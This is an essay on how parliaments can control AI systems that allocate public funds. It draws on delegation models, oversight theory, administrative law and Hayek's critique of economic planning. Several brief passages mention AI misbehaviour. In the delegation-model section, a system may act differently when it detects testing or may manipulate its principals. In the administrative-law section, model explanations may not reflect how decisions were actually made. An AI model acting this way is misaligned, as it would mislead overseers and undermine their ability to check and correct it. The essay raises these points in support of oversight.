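# Democratic accountability when AI systems allocate money, compute and other resources

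## What it takes for an elected body to control an allocator

Democratic accountability means that those who exercise public power answer for it to voters, either directly or through an elected body. New problems arise when a parliament approves a sum of money and an AI system decides who receives it. Suppose the sum is 200 million euros to insulate the homes of poor households. In the past, a ministry would have written rules for the fund, and its staff would have sorted the applications. Now an AI system reads the applications, estimates what each home needs and sets the size of every grant. It may do this better than the staff did, but the parliament still has to answer to voters for the result.

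An *allocator* is the person, office or machine that decides who gets which resources. An *accountable body* is an institution that voters can remove, such as a parliament, or one that answers to an institution they can remove. *Delegation* means handing a decision to another party while keeping the authority to take it back.

An accountable body has *effective control* of an allocator when it can set the ends, see what the allocator does, change it and stop it, in practice as well as in law. For the insulation fund, setting the ends means choosing between the coldest homes, the poorest families and the largest saving of fuel per euro, a choice that data cannot settle. Seeing what the allocator does means that members can find out who got a grant, who did not, and why. Changing it means that when a new majority alters the priorities, the next round of grants follows them. The parliament can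 stop the system only if somebody else can take over the work, and this condition is easy to lose. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn that a supplier may go bankrupt or lose interest in its product, and that a system a government depends on can be used for blackmail. A parliament in that position still has the legal right to switch the system off, but has nobody left who can sort the applications.

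An elected body can have more or less control over an allocator's goals. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists five roles for a democratic process, from least to most powerful. In the first, the process informs a decision that someone else makes. In the second, it specifies a decision that takes effect unless the other party vetoes it, and in the third, its decision is binding. In the fourth, binding processes start automatically under conditions fixed in advance, and in the fifth, the democratic side also governs when and how such processes run. The scale is for AI companies and regulators that share power with, for example, a citizens' assembly, but it also fits a parliament. If members publish a list of priorities and the supplier decides how to turn it into settings, the parliament has only informed the decision.

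### Controls before and after

An elected body can exercise some controls before the allocator starts work: it can set the mandate (what the money is for), a budget ceiling and an expiry date, and it can choose the allocator. A ceiling or an expiry date works even if nobody understands the allocator's reasoning. The 200 million euros run out however good or bad the ranking is. An expiry date also ends the delegation unless the parliament votes to renew it. This matters because legislatures rarely take back discretion once they have granted it. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reports this finding from earlier research.

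An elected body may choose an allocator with the wrong aims or too little skill, which economists call adverse selection. Once chosen, the allocator may also do things nobody observes, which they call moral hazard. Audits, complaints, court cases and dismissal come after the choice and address moral hazard. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, judged parliamentary government well suited to dealing with adverse selection but less certain to remedy moral hazard. Even the first advantage is doubtful with an AI system. Party colleagues have usually watched a future minister for years, whereas a newly bought system has no such record, and its supplier may replace the model inside it with an update.

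Political scientists describe the later controls with two terms from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the US Congress watches federal agencies. In *police-patrol* oversight, the legislature examines some of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for problems. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient for Congress, and that a legislature relying on them has not necessarily abandoned its duty. Members also have a selfish reason to avoid patrols. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), the political scientist Morris Fiorina pointed out in the 1980s that oversight takes time and effort and brings little electoral reward.

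Alarms, however, catch only some kinds of mistake. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) compares the problem to students who protest at a mark that is too low but keep quiet about one that is too high. Similarly, a household that an AI system wrongly refuses may complain, but one that it wrongly pays will not. Finding the wrongful payments takes a patrol, such as a yearly audit of a random sample of grants, and AI tools may make patrols cheaper. Overseers also stop listening to complainants with extreme views who protest at everything, which Cameron and Gordon call a "boy who cried wolf" problem. Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* uses 13 million public comments on proposed US agency rules to show that members of Congress respond selectively to complaints. Automation could weaken alarms further. When a system ranks a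 million homes from existing records, without asking for applications, it passes over people who never learn that they were considered, so they have no reason to complain.

Dismissing a machine does not punish it. Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability requires somebody who responds to penalties, and software has no salary, rank or freedom to lose. Sanctions therefore have to reach a person: the official who relied on the system, the head of the agency that bought it, or the minister. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between people and machines. They argue that such sinks result from design decisions, and that a government can avoid them if it keeps clear human lines of accountability and if the staff who work with a system can verify that it functions correctly.

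### When delegating pays

Political economists have a standard model of whether a legislature should delegate at all. It places every possible result on a line, and the legislature wants the result to be 0. The result x is the sum of the policy p and a shock ω:

x = p + ω

The shock stands for conditions the legislature cannot observe, such as the state of the houses or the price of materials. It averages zero and has variance s², the average of its squared size. The legislature's loss is x², so a miss of 4 is four times as bad as a miss of 2.

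If the legislature acts alone, its best policy is p = 0. The result then equals the shock, and the expected loss is s². An informed allocator sees the shock before choosing, but its target is b instead of 0. This gap between the allocator's target and the accountable body's is the allocator's *bias*. The allocator sets p = b − ω, which cancels the shock, so the result is always b and the loss is b². The legislature should delegate when b² is smaller than s². With s = 10 and b = 4, for example, the expected loss is 100 if the legislature acts alone and 16 if it delegates.

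This assumes that the legislature knows b. Classic models make the same assumption, but Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call it unrealistic for AI systems. A legislature that is unsure of the bias must use the average of b², which is the square of the mean bias plus its variance. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment on delegation to AI, has the same kind of term in its formula for the user's loss. If the bias has mean 2 and variance 121, the expected loss is 4 + 121 = 125, which is worse than acting alone. The legislature should therefore refuse this allocator, even though its target is on average closer to the legislature's than the earlier allocator's was (2 away instead of 4).

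Capability affects a different term of the loss. A weak allocator estimates the shock only roughly, which leaves an error in the result. If that error is independent of the bias, its variance adds to the loss. The table compares a weak allocator, which leaves an error variance of 64, with a perfectly informed one, against a benchmark loss of 100.

| Allocator | Error variance | Mean bias squared | Variance of bias | Expected loss |
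|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, aims known | 64 | 16 | 0 | 80 |
| Strong, aims known | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Weak, aims unverified | 64 | 4 | 121 | 189 |
| Strong, aims unverified | 0 | 4 | 121 | 125 |

Greater skill reduces the loss by 64 in both cases, so it always raises the gain from delegating, but it does not reduce the 121 due to bias. With these numbers, no improvement in skill would make the unverified allocator worth having. Better evidence about its aims would, because the strong version beats the legislature once the variance of its bias falls below 96.

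If conditions become harder to follow and s rises to 12, the loss from acting alone rises to 144. The unverified allocator, with a loss still at 125, becomes the better choice even though it has not improved. A legislature that falls behind events therefore has a reason to hand power to systems whose aims it cannot check.

The simple model leaves out time, and with it most of the value of control. Suppose the uncertain bias is either 13 or −9, with equal chances, which gives the same mean of 2 and variance of 121. The yearly loss is then 169 or 81. A legislature that can see the first year's results and reverse its decision will keep the allocator in the good case and act alone in the bad one. Its expected loss in each later year is the average of 81 and 100, or 90.5. Compared with acting alone, the trial year adds 25 to the expected loss and each later year saves 9.5, so the total savings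 exceed the added loss by the end of the fourth year. If the legislature can't observe the results and reverse its decision, the expected loss stays at 125 a year. The calculation assumes that the allocator will behave the same way after the trial as during it, which is hard to guarantee for a system that can tell when it is being tested.

Deciding how much to delegate is separate from deciding whom to trust. Herrmann and colleagues discuss what it would take to let an AI system make every decision. Even if the system shares its principal's values, this requires "total trust": for every quantity and every threshold t, a principal who learns that the system expects the quantity to be at least t must also expect it to be at least t. If their values may differ, the principal must also come to agree with the system's ranking of the options after learning its beliefs and aims. Hardly any real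 allocator would meet these conditions. Delegating a defined kind of decision requires much less, and a moderately misaligned system can be worth using if it is accurate enough. A parliament might therefore sensibly delegate the insulation fund but not the budget. Herrmann and colleagues also point out, and the table does not show, that a more capable system has options people lack, including sophisticated manipulation, and faces different decisions from those its principal would have faced. A bias measured on today's grants may therefore be a poor guide to the system's bias in the decisions it will face.

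The obvious safeguard is to have an official approve each decision. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) offers a way to work out how much control this gives. It models an agency in which a subordinate makes the first choice and a boss can replace it, but only by spending time and effort. Suppose the boss's loss is the square of the result's distance from the boss's target, and overruling takes effort equivalent to a loss of 9. The boss then leaves alone any result within 3 units of the target, so a subordinate who knows this can place the result exactly 3 units off. Jo was writing about civil servants, but an official with hundreds of machine-written decisions to approve in a day is in much the same position as the boss. The more effort overruling takes, the more the machine's first choice determines the outcome. This comes close to *agenda power*, the influence gained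 by choosing which proposals others may vote on.

Jo's result also contradicts the "ally principle", the rule that a legislature should pick the agent whose aims are nearest its own. It fails too in Groll and O'Halloran's model, where an industry's pressure on an agency pulls the result towards weaker regulation. If the pull is 3 units, Congress does best with an agency whose own target is 3 units stricter than Congress's. Under strong enough pressure, the agency proposes what the industry wants from the start, so the industry no longer needs to lobby and observers would see no lobbying. This is a case of *capture*, control of a public decision by an interest that the decision-maker should have served impartially or restrained.

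### Limited discretion

The legislature can also take a middle course between keeping a decision and giving it away, by setting a policy and letting the allocator depart from it by no more than a fixed distance d. Suppose the allocator's bias is 13 or −9, as before, and the shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between about −17.3 and 17.3, which gives the variance of 100 used above. If the allocator may move policy by at most 4 units in either direction, the expected loss is about 74, well below the 100 from keeping the decision and the 125 from giving it away. The largest shocks cause most of the loss, and in those cases the allocator and the legislature would move policy in the same direction. When the shock is small they may disagree, but the limit caps the resulting harm.

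Choosing d this way requires knowing how often different conditions arise. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a principal who lacks this knowledge and therefore minimises the worst-case loss. They assume that conditions range from 0 to 1 and that the agent always wants a higher action than the principal does, like a manager who prefers large investments. Among fixed rules, partial delegation brings no benefit, because full delegation is best if the bias is at most 1/2 and allowing no discretion is best if it is larger. Randomising can reduce the worst-case loss. With a bias of exactly 1/2, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 1/4, but this falls to 3/16 if the principal imposes the action 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1.

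The best rule has a default action that is always available, a forbidden band just above it, and beyond that a range of free choice whose limits vary at random. For the insulation fund, this would mean a standard grant for every eligible home, no slightly larger grants, and a range of much larger ones for homes in exceptionally bad condition. The forbidden band stops an allocator that favours big grants from nudging every award upwards. A parliament would find the random limits hard to defend to an applicant, but the default and the forbidden band are useful without them. He and colleagues also show that the rule remains optimal when the principal is unsure of the allocator's bias, as long as she knows the largest it could be and designs for that, though this upper bound is hard to establish for an AI system.

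### What administrative law suggests

Legislatures have long dealt with agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on US administrative law, the rules that govern how agencies use delegated power. The paper is about using AI systems to help govern AI, and it presents its analysis as preliminary, but most of its lessons apply to any allocator.

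Delegation should have a specific and limited purpose. Under a 1928 Supreme Court decision, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and on questions of major significance it has to be extremely explicit about what it is delegating. For an AI allocator, "lower the heating bills of the poorest fifth of households" is a better mandate than "spend the money well", because a court or an auditor could check the grants against it. Someone other than the allocator must also have the final say on what the mandate means. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes, on the view that it left them too much autonomy. An allocator that interprets its own objective would also have too much autonomy.

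Some decisions might be reserved entirely for people. Caputo's examples are the thresholds at which a risk counts as critical and the military use of autonomous AI, which people should design themselves or at least closely direct. By the same reasoning, a parliament could let a machine rank homes but set the total budget itself and decide how much weight to give poverty relative to fuel savings.

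Judges also review an agency's procedure. They often cannot tell whether a technical decision is right, but they can check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its real reasons rather than a plausible story composed afterwards. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems. But Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, note that the explanations language models give may not reflect the actual basis of a decision, even when they sound authoritative. A duty to give reasons could then produce a fluent justification for every grant but little insight into how it was decided. Caputo hopes for more from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and from monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The value of requiring reasons depends on whether these methods become reliable. If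 they do, overseers might learn more about how a machine reached a decision than they can about how an official did.

US agencies publish proposed rules and take public comments before adopting them, which gives people a chance to object and brings in local knowledge. Caputo proposes that AI systems making governance decisions should have to consider and answer such comments. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI company has to allocate a limited supply of red-teaming, the work of attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses. Caputo suggests that an AI system could make these allocations if it explained its choices and a person approved very large shifts.

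### From checking outputs to monitoring conduct

How much control an accountable body can exercise depends on the kind of system it has installed. Rystrøm and colleagues sort the AI in public administration into five types, including the four described here. Hand-coded systems, such as the benefits software in several US states, apply rules that people wrote. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can inspect those rules; one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a simple statistical formula to score the risk of child abuse. Black-box systems are hard even for experts to inspect, so auditors have to test their behaviour instead. General-purpose systems, such as chatbots built on large language models, also make the body dependent on an outside developer. New York City's chatbot for business owners, a weak example of this type, wrongly told employers that they could take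 a cut of their workers' tips.

The fifth type is the agentic system, which pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions along the way. An official can check a risk score or a chatbot's answer before anyone relies on it. But an agent running the insulation fund might order surveys, negotiate with builders and pay them, so the money would be gone before there was a finished result to audit. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that overseers have to move from evaluating outputs afterwards to monitoring the system as it acts, and must be able to constrain it and intervene midway. The parliament's power to "stop" the system would then require a person with the authority, information and time to halt a payment already under way.

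Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found none that studied an agent at work in public administration. Nineteen papers clearly dealt with black-box systems and 11 with general-purpose ones, but in 50 (55%) the reviewers could not tell what type of system was studied. The absence of agents may partly reflect timing, since agents are recent and the reviewers chose papers by citations. Still, the existing findings on human oversight come largely from systems whose outputs an official could check one at a time, and Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such findings do not carry over to agents that act without a review of each step.

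## Hayek's argument that a parliament cannot control an economic plan

The delegation model assumes that the legislature has a target. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who taught in London, denied that a parliament has one after it delegates the direction of a whole economy. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) wrote mainly for British socialists, who hoped to plan the economy after the war and keep their parliament. He assumed the planners would be civil servants, but most of his argument also applies to a machine, because it does not depend on how clever the planner is.

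### From a mandate to a single planner

In Chapter 5, "Planning and Democracy", Hayek argues that a government that directs all economic activity needs a complete ranking of ends, in which every need of every person has its place. It must make an enormous number of choices, such as between more milk for children and better wages for farm workers, and phrases like "the common good" don't determine any of them.

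Hayek gave several reasons why nobody can supply the detailed ranking of ends that a full plan requires. In a market people choose for themselves, so they have never had to form common opinions on most of the planner's questions, and they hold either no view or conflicting ones. No mind could survey all the needs that compete for resources. Only individuals rank ends, and their rankings are partial and often inconsistent with one another. The *agreement problem* is his claim that no democratic majority holds the ranking a full plan needs.

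Agreement becomes rarer as the state takes on more. Almost everyone wants some public functions and a substantial majority wants others, but eventually there are nearly as many opinions as people. Hayek thought a large state could not limit itself to functions people agree on, because beyond a certain size its decisions dominate the rest of the economy. He pointed to Germany in 1928, where by an official estimate public authorities controlled the use of 53% of national income. This figure is a weak point in his case, since public spending in France has exceeded half of GDP for decades and France still holds free elections. But much of that money goes on pensions and benefits, which people spend as they like, so the state does not have to decide which of their purchases matter most. Hayek's argument therefore depends more on how many detailed choices a government makes than on the share of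 income it handles.

Hayek compared voters who agree only that there should be a plan to people who commit themselves to a journey together before agreeing where to go. Parliament then has to turn the mandate into one particular plan, and it gets stuck. Majorities form when members choose between a few alternatives, but there may be no majority for any one of a vast number of possible plans. Members also can't decide on a plan clause by clause, as they would on an ordinary bill, because its parts depend on each other. For example, an amendment that moves steel from railways to housing also changes how much coal the railways can carry to the brickworks.

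Parliament therefore delegates the plan to experts, usually on the grounds that the work is technical. Hayek replied that civil law is just as technical, yet nobody suggests leaving it to experts. Legislators can agree on general rules of civil law, but they hand over the plan because they disagree about its ends. The experts then have to choose the ends as well as the means. Unlike a general, who is given a single goal and works out how to reach it, an economic planner is given no such goal, because only someone who knows all the facts can tell which ends conflict and what each would require giving up. In the terms of the delegation model, nobody can measure the allocator's bias, because there is no agreed goal to measure it against.

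Hayek argued that if parliament gave coal, transport and farming to separate boards, their plans would not fit together. He expected this to produce growing demands for the government, or one person, to have power to act alone. He quoted Harold Laski, a political scientist and Labour Party thinker, who had proposed in 1932 that a Labour government should confine the House of Commons to airing grievances and discussing general principles. Departments would make the detailed law by order, and members could challenge an order through a vote of no confidence.

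The sociologist Karl Mannheim believed that parliament would remain in charge of a planned economy, because if it can supervise a few government controls, it can supervise many. Hayek answered that parliament can control an agent only when it has first agreed on the aim. Otherwise it receives a plan that "has to be accepted or rejected as a whole". Members may criticise parts of the plan, but the planners can nearly always describe those parts as essential, and no majority can agree on an alternative. Hayek conceded that parliament could see some of what the planners do, and could expose flagrant abuses and get particular faults corrected. But he denied that it could set the ends or change the plan, and thought that in the end it would only choose the people who hold almost absolute power.

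### Two ways for a majority to fail

Hayek wrote that every member of a parliament might prefer some plan to no plan, yet no single plan might win a majority against having none. Suppose there are three members and three plans, and each member ranks their own plan first, no plan second and the other two plans last. Every plan then loses to no plan by two votes to one, so the parliament adopts none. This happens only if there is no compromise that two of the three members would prefer to no plan. Hayek thought compromise plans would be incoherent, but that depends partly on how hard people look for a good one.

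A different failure can occur even when many proposals are acceptable. Suppose three equal-sized groups, A, B and C, have to divide 100 units of steel or electricity, and each votes for whichever division gives it more.

| Current division (A, B, C) | Proposal that beats it | Groups in favour |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | A and C |
| (60, 0, 40) | (0, 45, 55) | B and C |
| (0, 45, 55) | (50, 50, 0) | A and B |

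The third vote brings the groups back to where they started. Any division can be defeated, because at least one group has something and the other two can vote to take it and share it between them. Even a nearly equal split of (34, 33, 33) loses to (50, 50, 0). Better data would not help an allocator discover the majority's will, because there is no majority will here. The division that survives depends on the order of the votes and on who decides when to stop.

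Such cycles do not arise when the dispute is only about an amount. If each voter has a preferred total and likes other totals less the further they are from it, the median voter's preferred total beats every alternative. A parliament can therefore give a coherent instruction about how much to spend on insulating homes more easily than about how to divide the money between regions. Real parliaments also cycle less than the example suggests, partly because parties and committees restrict who may propose what, though this gives power to the people who can still make proposals.

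### What a take-it-or-leave-it vote costs

The standard model of agenda power comes from the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, who in 1978 analysed decisions like those Oregon voters made on school budgets. A proposer makes one offer, and if voters reject it, a fallback that everyone knows beforehand takes effect. Suppose the median voter wants spending of 60 and the fallback is 30. She minds spending that is 30 too high as much as spending that is 30 too low, so she prefers any proposal between 30 and 90 to the fallback. If she votes yes when indifferent, a proposer who wants the largest possible budget can ask for 90 and win.

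With a median voter who wants m and a fallback r below m, the most the proposer can get is

2m − r

A fallback of 55 would limit the proposer to 65, while a fallback of zero would allow 120. The worse the consequences of rejection, the further the proposer can move from what the median voter wants. Under full planning, rejection could leave factories without orders and shops without deliveries. The vote Hayek described on an entire plan would then give the planner a great deal of agenda power, even though the parliament kept its formal veto.

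In the model, a parliament could respond in three ways. If members may amend the proposal, they can replace 90 with 60. They can raise the fallback, for example by keeping last year's plan in force until a majority approves a new one. They can also invite a second proposal, since one of 70 would defeat one of 90.

A more skilled allocator makes matters worse in this model, whereas in the delegation model more skill always raised the gain from delegating. Suppose the median voter is equally likely to want 50 or 60, the proposer does not know which, and the fallback is still 30. An offer of 70 passes in both cases. An offer of 90 passes only in the second and leaves the budget at 30 in the first, for an average of 60, so a proposer who wants a large budget does better to ask for 70. An AI system that could predict the members' votes would ask for 70 in the first case and 90 in the second, raising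 the average budget to 80 solely by knowing the voters better.

### The rule of law

In chapter 6 of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek considered how a plan affects the people who live under it. He defined the rule of law to mean that government is bound in everything it does by fixed rules announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its powers and arrange their lives accordingly. The Highway Code, for example, sets out how people must drive but not where they must go. A planner who decides how many pigs farmers should raise or how many buses should run cannot deduce the answer from a general rule. The planner has to decide according to the circumstances of the moment and weigh some people's interests against others'.

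If a statute allows a board to do as it pleases, everything the board does is legal, but Hayek would still call its power arbitrary. He observed that as planning spreads, legislators increasingly write words such as "fair" and "reasonable" into the law. Such words leave the real decision to whoever handles the case, as does a mandate to "spend the money well".

A machine applying a published formula that fixes every insulation grant in advance, with no exceptions, meets one half of Hayek's test better than an official with wide discretion. But Hayek also wanted lawmakers not to know whom a rule would help. To be impartial, he wrote, "means to have no answer to certain questions", and he thought a legislature that can foresee a law's effects on particular people is choosing between them. With a good enough forecasting system, members could know before a vote which households would gain from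 each version of a general tax law. On Hayek's reasoning they would then be taking sides even while legislating in general terms, so better AI strengthens this part of his case.

### Finer's reply

*Road to Reaction* (Finer, 1945) is an angry book-length reply to Hayek by the British political scientist Herman Finer. Alongside the insults, Finer made several serious points about how legislatures work. He objected that nobody had ever asked for agreement on everything. When a majority cannot decide a matter, it goes as far as it can and postpones the rest, often until voters have had their say. Parties also debate the ends of a plan in public before a government promises one. In 1945 Labour told voters which industries it would nationalise, including coal, iron and steel, and the Conservatives published their own proposals on employment, housing and health care. Nor was Finer worried about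 taking management out of party politics. Public corporations such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, which ran dams and power stations in the American South, left technical work to managers while elected politicians kept control of the purpose.

Postponement works well if the matters are separable, since a legislature can decide on school meals this year and railways the next. It works less well for a plan whose parts depend on each other, which is the only kind Hayek thought deserved the name. Postponement also leaves the fallback in force, and the agenda model shows how much can depend on that fallback. In 1945 the economist and Labour politician Evan Durbin denied that planners wanted a plan of this kind. Makovi (2016) reports in *The Freedom of the Prices* that Durbin described planning as a principle of administration rather than a fixed budget of production, with public boards answering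 to an economic authority that depended on parliament. Under that kind of planning, a majority has to agree only on a few large priorities, which it can revise every year, and this is much easier than agreeing on a complete plan.

Finer used Hayek's favourite example of the rule of law, the Highway Code, against him. The Ministry of Transport had drafted the Code under powers delegated by Parliament, with help from motorists', cyclists' and pedestrians' associations, and had then submitted it to Parliament for approval. The law on which it rested did tell people where they could not go, as one-way streets show. Finer added that markets are hardly predictable for the people in them, citing League of Nations figures that showed the price of copper falling by half four times within about twenty years, each time in two years or less. Because Hayek had admitted that his distinction between general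 rules and particular orders blurs in practice, these examples do not refute it, but they make it hard to use as a test of which powers a parliament may delegate.

### Britain between 1945 and 1951

Labour won the 1945 election with a large majority and a promise to plan. It nationalised several industries and kept many wartime controls. In its *Economic Survey for 1947*, the government promised that democratic planning would preserve as much free choice for citizens as possible, but it also claimed the task of saying "which things are the most important". Hayek quoted both passages in his foreword to the 1956 American edition, which *Hayek's prefaces to Road to Serfdom* (2013) reproduces at length. He pointed out that only six months later the same government restored the power to conscript labour in peacetime.

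The government used the Control of Engagement Order, in force from October 1947, to require most hiring to go through its employment exchanges. According to a speech in Hansard's *Control of Engagement Order* (1949), part of the official record of Parliament's debates, a person out of work could refuse three jobs, but the government could direct them to a job once they refused a fourth. The government also put what members called a ring fence around coal mining and farming, to keep workers in those industries. The wartime regulation behind the order went much further, allowing the minister, or any local office of the ministry, to send any person to any job, as a speaker explained in Hansard (1947).

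Up to this point, events followed Hayek's sequence fairly closely. Parliament had agreed that there should be planning, officials held broad powers to decide individual cases, and the House could vote to annul the order but not amend it. But officials rarely used their power to direct people to new jobs. Hansard (1948) records that in the first year the employment exchanges filled 4,519,000 vacancies and the ministry directed 29 people to new jobs, or about one for every 156,000 vacancies filled. The total was still 29 when the order ended (Hansard, 1950), so nobody had received such a direction since September 1948. Another 668 people had received orders to stay in mining or farming.

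Hayek wrote in his foreword that the power was never used, but it was used on 697 people. His main point does not depend on the number, because he argued that few people wait to be coerced once they know the authorities can coerce them. The Conservative David Maxwell Fyfe made a similar point in the 1949 debate. William Blyton, a Labour member from a mining constituency, replied that the unemployed had experienced direction long before the order. Between the wars, a labour exchange could stop a man's benefit if he refused a job, and miners had gone from the north-east to the pits of Kent and Yorkshire because of hunger. Blyton thought that being offered four jobs under the order was better treatment. The number of formal directions is therefore a poor measure of coercion, with or without the order.

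Parliament was more active than the helpless assembly that Hayek describes in chapter 5. Its members obtained the figures above by questioning the minister. Hansard's *Control of Engagement Order* (1947) shows that a Labour member, Rhys Davies, moved to annul the order in the autumn of 1947. According to Maxwell Fyfe, the government's majority of about 200 once fell to 45 in a vote on the subject. The House rejected annulment again in December 1949. The election of February 1950 then cut Labour's overall majority to five, and in March the minister of labour, George Isaacs, revoked the order. Hansard records that Isaacs told the House that for six months the essential industries had found enough workers without a single direction, and that the opposition jeered that the election had changed the government's mind. Both explanations may be true. Either way, the government lost little by giving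 up the power, because the exchanges went on filling jobs without it.

In a 1956 foreword, Hayek accepted that six years of Labour government had produced nothing like a totalitarian state. He said critics had missed one of his main points, that extensive government control changes the character of a people over one or two generations. This differs from the claim in chapter 5, whose steps an observer could check as they happened. The Cato Institute quotes him as doubting, in the same foreword, "whether it can be said that the Rule of Law still prevails in Britain". By then, an ordinary election had removed the government that made the order.

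### Does the argument cover anything short of full planning?

Economists still dispute what the British evidence proves, because they disagree about what Hayek predicted. Farrant and McPhail (2010), in *Does F.A. Hayek's Road to Serfdom Deserve to Make a Comeback?*, read him as claiming that even the American welfare system would lead to totalitarian government. It has not, so on their reading he was wrong. Farrant also identified a gap in Hayek's argument, summarised in *Caldwell vs Farrant round two* (2011), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour. Hayek may have shown that a full plan needs a dictator, but planners who value liberty more than the plan can abandon the plan. The British government did this with its labour order.

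Bruce Caldwell, the general editor of Hayek's collected works, reads *The Road to Serfdom* more narrowly. In *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State* (2010), he argues that the book attacked state ownership of the means of production, which British socialists were then demanding; the Labour conference of 1942 had passed a resolution for nationalisation. No elected government has adopted full socialist planning, so nobody can test Hayek's prediction directly. Caldwell thinks the Soviet Union, North Korea and Cuba bear out Hayek's account of life under such a plan, though none of them reached it by the democratic route Hayek described. Caldwell finds Hayek's warnings about the welfare state in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later works, where Hayek argues that many small interventions slowly erode liberty.

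Each side can find support in Hayek's 1956 foreword. He wrote that the "hot socialism" against which the book was mainly directed was nearly dead in the West. But he also warned that without new aims Britain would drift in the same direction that outright socialism would have taken it, only more slowly. He insisted that a strong tradition of political liberty is no safeguard. Crooked Timber's *Hayek and the Welfare State, Yet Again* (2012) points out that his defenders therefore cannot cite the Swedes' love of liberty to explain why Sweden has stayed free with a welfare state.

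The narrow reading fits the logic of chapter 5 better. Agreement gets harder the more ends an allocator has to rank, so the argument is weak against a single fund with a clear purpose but strong against a plan for everything. *Hayek's Zombie Idea* (2010), another post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objected that a book about policies nobody adopted, and nobody now advocates, would have only marginal historical interest. That was fair in 2010, but it is less so once people expect machines capable of running such a plan. Farrant's objection also assumes that the planners can retreat, as they could in 1950, but a government may be unable to do so if nobody is left to take over the allocator's work.

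### The knowledge problem and Lange's procedure

Hayek's best-known argument against planning is a separate one, made in his essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Even if everyone agreed on the ends, the planner would lack the facts, which are scattered among millions of people who know their own machines, customers and neighbourhoods. This is the *knowledge problem*. Prices deal with it by passing on only what each person needs. In Hayek's example, which the economist Daron Acemoglu retells in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, a shortage of tin raises its price, and users economise on tin without knowing what caused the shortage. Solving the knowledge problem would not produce agreement on ends, so a fully informed planner could still face a divided parliament.

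Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, had already answered an earlier version of the knowledge argument in 1936 and 1937. In his scheme, the planning board announces a price for each good instead of collecting the facts itself. It instructs the managers of state firms to treat that price as given, to produce as cheaply as they can, and to expand output until the cost of one more unit equals the price. Consumers buy what they like. The board raises the price of a good if there is a shortage and lowers it if stocks pile up.

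The board could find a price for insulation panels by trial and error. Suppose that at a price p, buyers want 120 − 2p thousand panels and factories make 4p thousand, but the board knows neither formula. It starts at a price of 10, sees that buyers want 100 thousand panels while factories make 40 thousand, and raises the price by 1 for every 10 thousand panels missing. The next prices are 16, 18.4 and 19.36, and the shortage falls from 60 thousand to 24 thousand, then 9.6 thousand, then 3.84 thousand. The price approaches 20, at which factories make the 80 thousand panels that buyers want. Electricity market operators now use computers to calculate prices that likewise balance supply and demand, in many places every few minutes.

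Hayek objected that this works in theory because it assumes standard goods and constant conditions. Many real goods are made to order, circumstances change before a board can adjust thousands of prices, and a manager often learns the cheapest method only by competing with others to find it. Late in life, Lange thought computers had solved the problem, and wrote that a machine could solve the equations in less than a second. Faster calculation answers Hayek's objection that a board would adjust prices too slowly, but not his objection that managers often need competition to discover the cheapest method.

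The procedure also reduces the agreement problem, a point Hayek's critics could have made more use of. Consumers decide between shoes and bus rides by spending their own money, so parliament need not rank the two. Parliament still has to settle how to distribute incomes, how much the country should invest, and which public goods to provide. These are large questions, but there are far fewer of them than under a plan that fixes the output of everything. An allocator that sets prices under such a mandate would leave parliament with much more control than one that sets quantities and issues orders.

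### What a highly capable AI would change

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, a working paper from about 2020, Gmeiner and Harper proposed a test for AI planners, modelled on Alan Turing's test for thinking machines. An AI planner passes if the incentives it creates are indistinguishable from those that market prices produce. They accepted that phones, connected machines and payment records now supply much of the information that earlier planners lacked, and that enough computing power could handle the optimisation. But they expected errors in the data to multiply as they passed along supply chains, and judged that the AI of the day could not plan even a small economy. That judgement is now dated, because they did not have systems that can question thousands of managers at once and check their answers against deliveries.

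Their point about motives has held up better. People who want resources will give the planner false information, much as some drivers in their example put a mannequin in the passenger seat to use a carpool lane. A more capable system will detect more of this, but the people who give it information will probably have capable systems too.

Acemoglu doubts that AI can gather everything a planner would need. Hayek wrote that some knowledge by its nature "cannot enter into statistics", and he stressed adaptation to change, which creates new information rather than using what already exists. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela go further in "On the Feasibility of Technosocialism" (2023). They argue that more computing power would not solve the problem, because prices carry knowledge that comes into being only when owners bargain over things they could keep. A planner who abolishes that bargaining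 therefore loses the knowledge needed to compute a plan. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig are among those who expect the obstacle to shrink, arguing that AI makes local knowledge easier to record and move.

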